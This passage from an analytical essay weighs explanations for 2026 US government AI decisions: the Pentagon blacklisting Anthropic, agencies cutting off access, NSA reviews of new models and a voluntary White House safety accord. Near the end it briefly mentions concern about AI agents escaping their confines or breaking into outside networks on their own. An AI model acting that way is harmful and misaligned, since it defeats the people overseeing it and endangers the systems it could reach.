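Officials who cared only about having the best AI as soon as possible would probably have accepted the restrictions. The decision fits Halperin's point about autonomy better.

Capture by industry doesn't fit well either, because a Pentagon doing what the technology industry wanted would not have blacklisted Anthropic, one of the industry's leading companies. OpenAI, a competitor, did gain, announcing its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. But four technology trade associations filed a joint brief on Anthropic's side, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another.

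A judgment about military needs can also explain the demand for control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

But this judgment explains only part of what Hegseth did. A customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it. Hegseth also told contractors to stop using Anthropic for work unrelated to the military, which gave commanders no extra control over Claude. That order looks more like a punishment, and perhaps a warning to other companies not to ask for similar limits.

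#### How far the president's order reached

Trump's role is clearest outside the Pentagon. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", "per POTUS" (President of the United States). The Treasury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs also cut off or refused access within days. These agencies had no part in the Pentagon's contract talks, so the simplest explanation is that they were following orders.

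Trump's order doesn't explain the Pentagon's original demand, though. Michael had been negotiating for almost three months by then, and Hegseth had already required "any lawful use" language in his January memorandum.

The order also had limits, since the NSA kept using Mythos. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a July 9 memo in which the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find all their Anthropic products by August 1 and remove them by September 1, almost a month before the Pentagon's own deadline. ChinaTechNews reported that by mid-August contractors had heard they could ignore these instructions for now. This reversal came before Lin's final ruling, so the ruling can't have caused it. More likely, the purge was proving costly or disruptive.

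The Pentagon may not have lost much capability. In September, Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and that xAI's Grok was much faster than both, though he had obvious reasons to say so. In October, Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

Another official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. But the official mostly blamed the government's setup, which didn't let him build AI agents or connect a model to his email. In any case, Hegseth couldn't have known in February how good the replacements would be.

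### Reviews of new models

The government's approach to frontier AI changed in mid-2026. On June 2 Trump ordered the voluntary testing program in which the NSA has a central role. Two days later, Michael said he was concerned about "cyber weapons" such as Mythos, according to Stassis.

In early August, officials told leading AI companies that the government would review their new models. The review was meant to prevent anyone from using the models to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons, according to ChinaTechNews.

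The timing suggests that officials were responding to evidence. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, after briefing senior officials on it, and Trump signed his order eight weeks later. His administration had disliked regulating AI and was fighting Anthropic in court, so the order was an unlikely choice. CIA Director John Ratcliffe's comparison of AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons" also makes more sense after Mythos than it would have a year earlier.

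The same events also gave the NSA new work testing models, and perhaps the CIA more to find out about foreign ones. Michael may also have been following the president's lead, since he commented on cyber weapons only after Trump had acted.

The rules for the reviews help distinguish between these explanations. They exempt open models (those anyone can download and modify), including many Chinese ones. An executive whose company had heard about the policy from officials said the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

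The exemption for open models fits neither explanation very well. Officials who were following only the evidence about danger should have wanted to review open models too, and so should an agency that wanted the biggest possible mission. The reason may be practical, because the government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Trump also wants agencies to use open-source AI, so his preferences may have mattered more than the agencies' own.

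The dangers on the government's list are mostly things an enemy might do with AI, as Friedman's theory would predict. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump had shown no concern in recent weeks about AI agents escaping their confines or breaking into outside networks on their own. But Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with companies. Lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc".

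On September 29 Trump and AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Hiring private auditors gives the NSA no new staff or authority, so a wish for a bigger mission poorly explains this part of the accord. One of the six companies is Anthropic, even though the appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's claim that it was a supply-chain risk. This is further evidence that few people in the administration expected sabotage.

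These commitments don't limit how fast the companies train new models. Officials responded to Mythos by checking models more carefully, but they kept rejecting a slowdown. Strategic judgment can explain this, because a short review uses up much less of the American lead than a long pause. Agency interest can too, because a review gives an agency access and influence, while a pause only makes it wait. Orders from above can also explain it, since Trump had asked for reviews but not for a slowdown.

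An order to prepare for a mutual slowdown would distinguish the three explanations much better. Officials who were only following orders would probably change their position within days, as many agencies did with Anthropic. Those who believed the argument about China would ask how inspectors could catch cheating. Agencies protecting their own interests would ask for exemptions even if the inspections worked.
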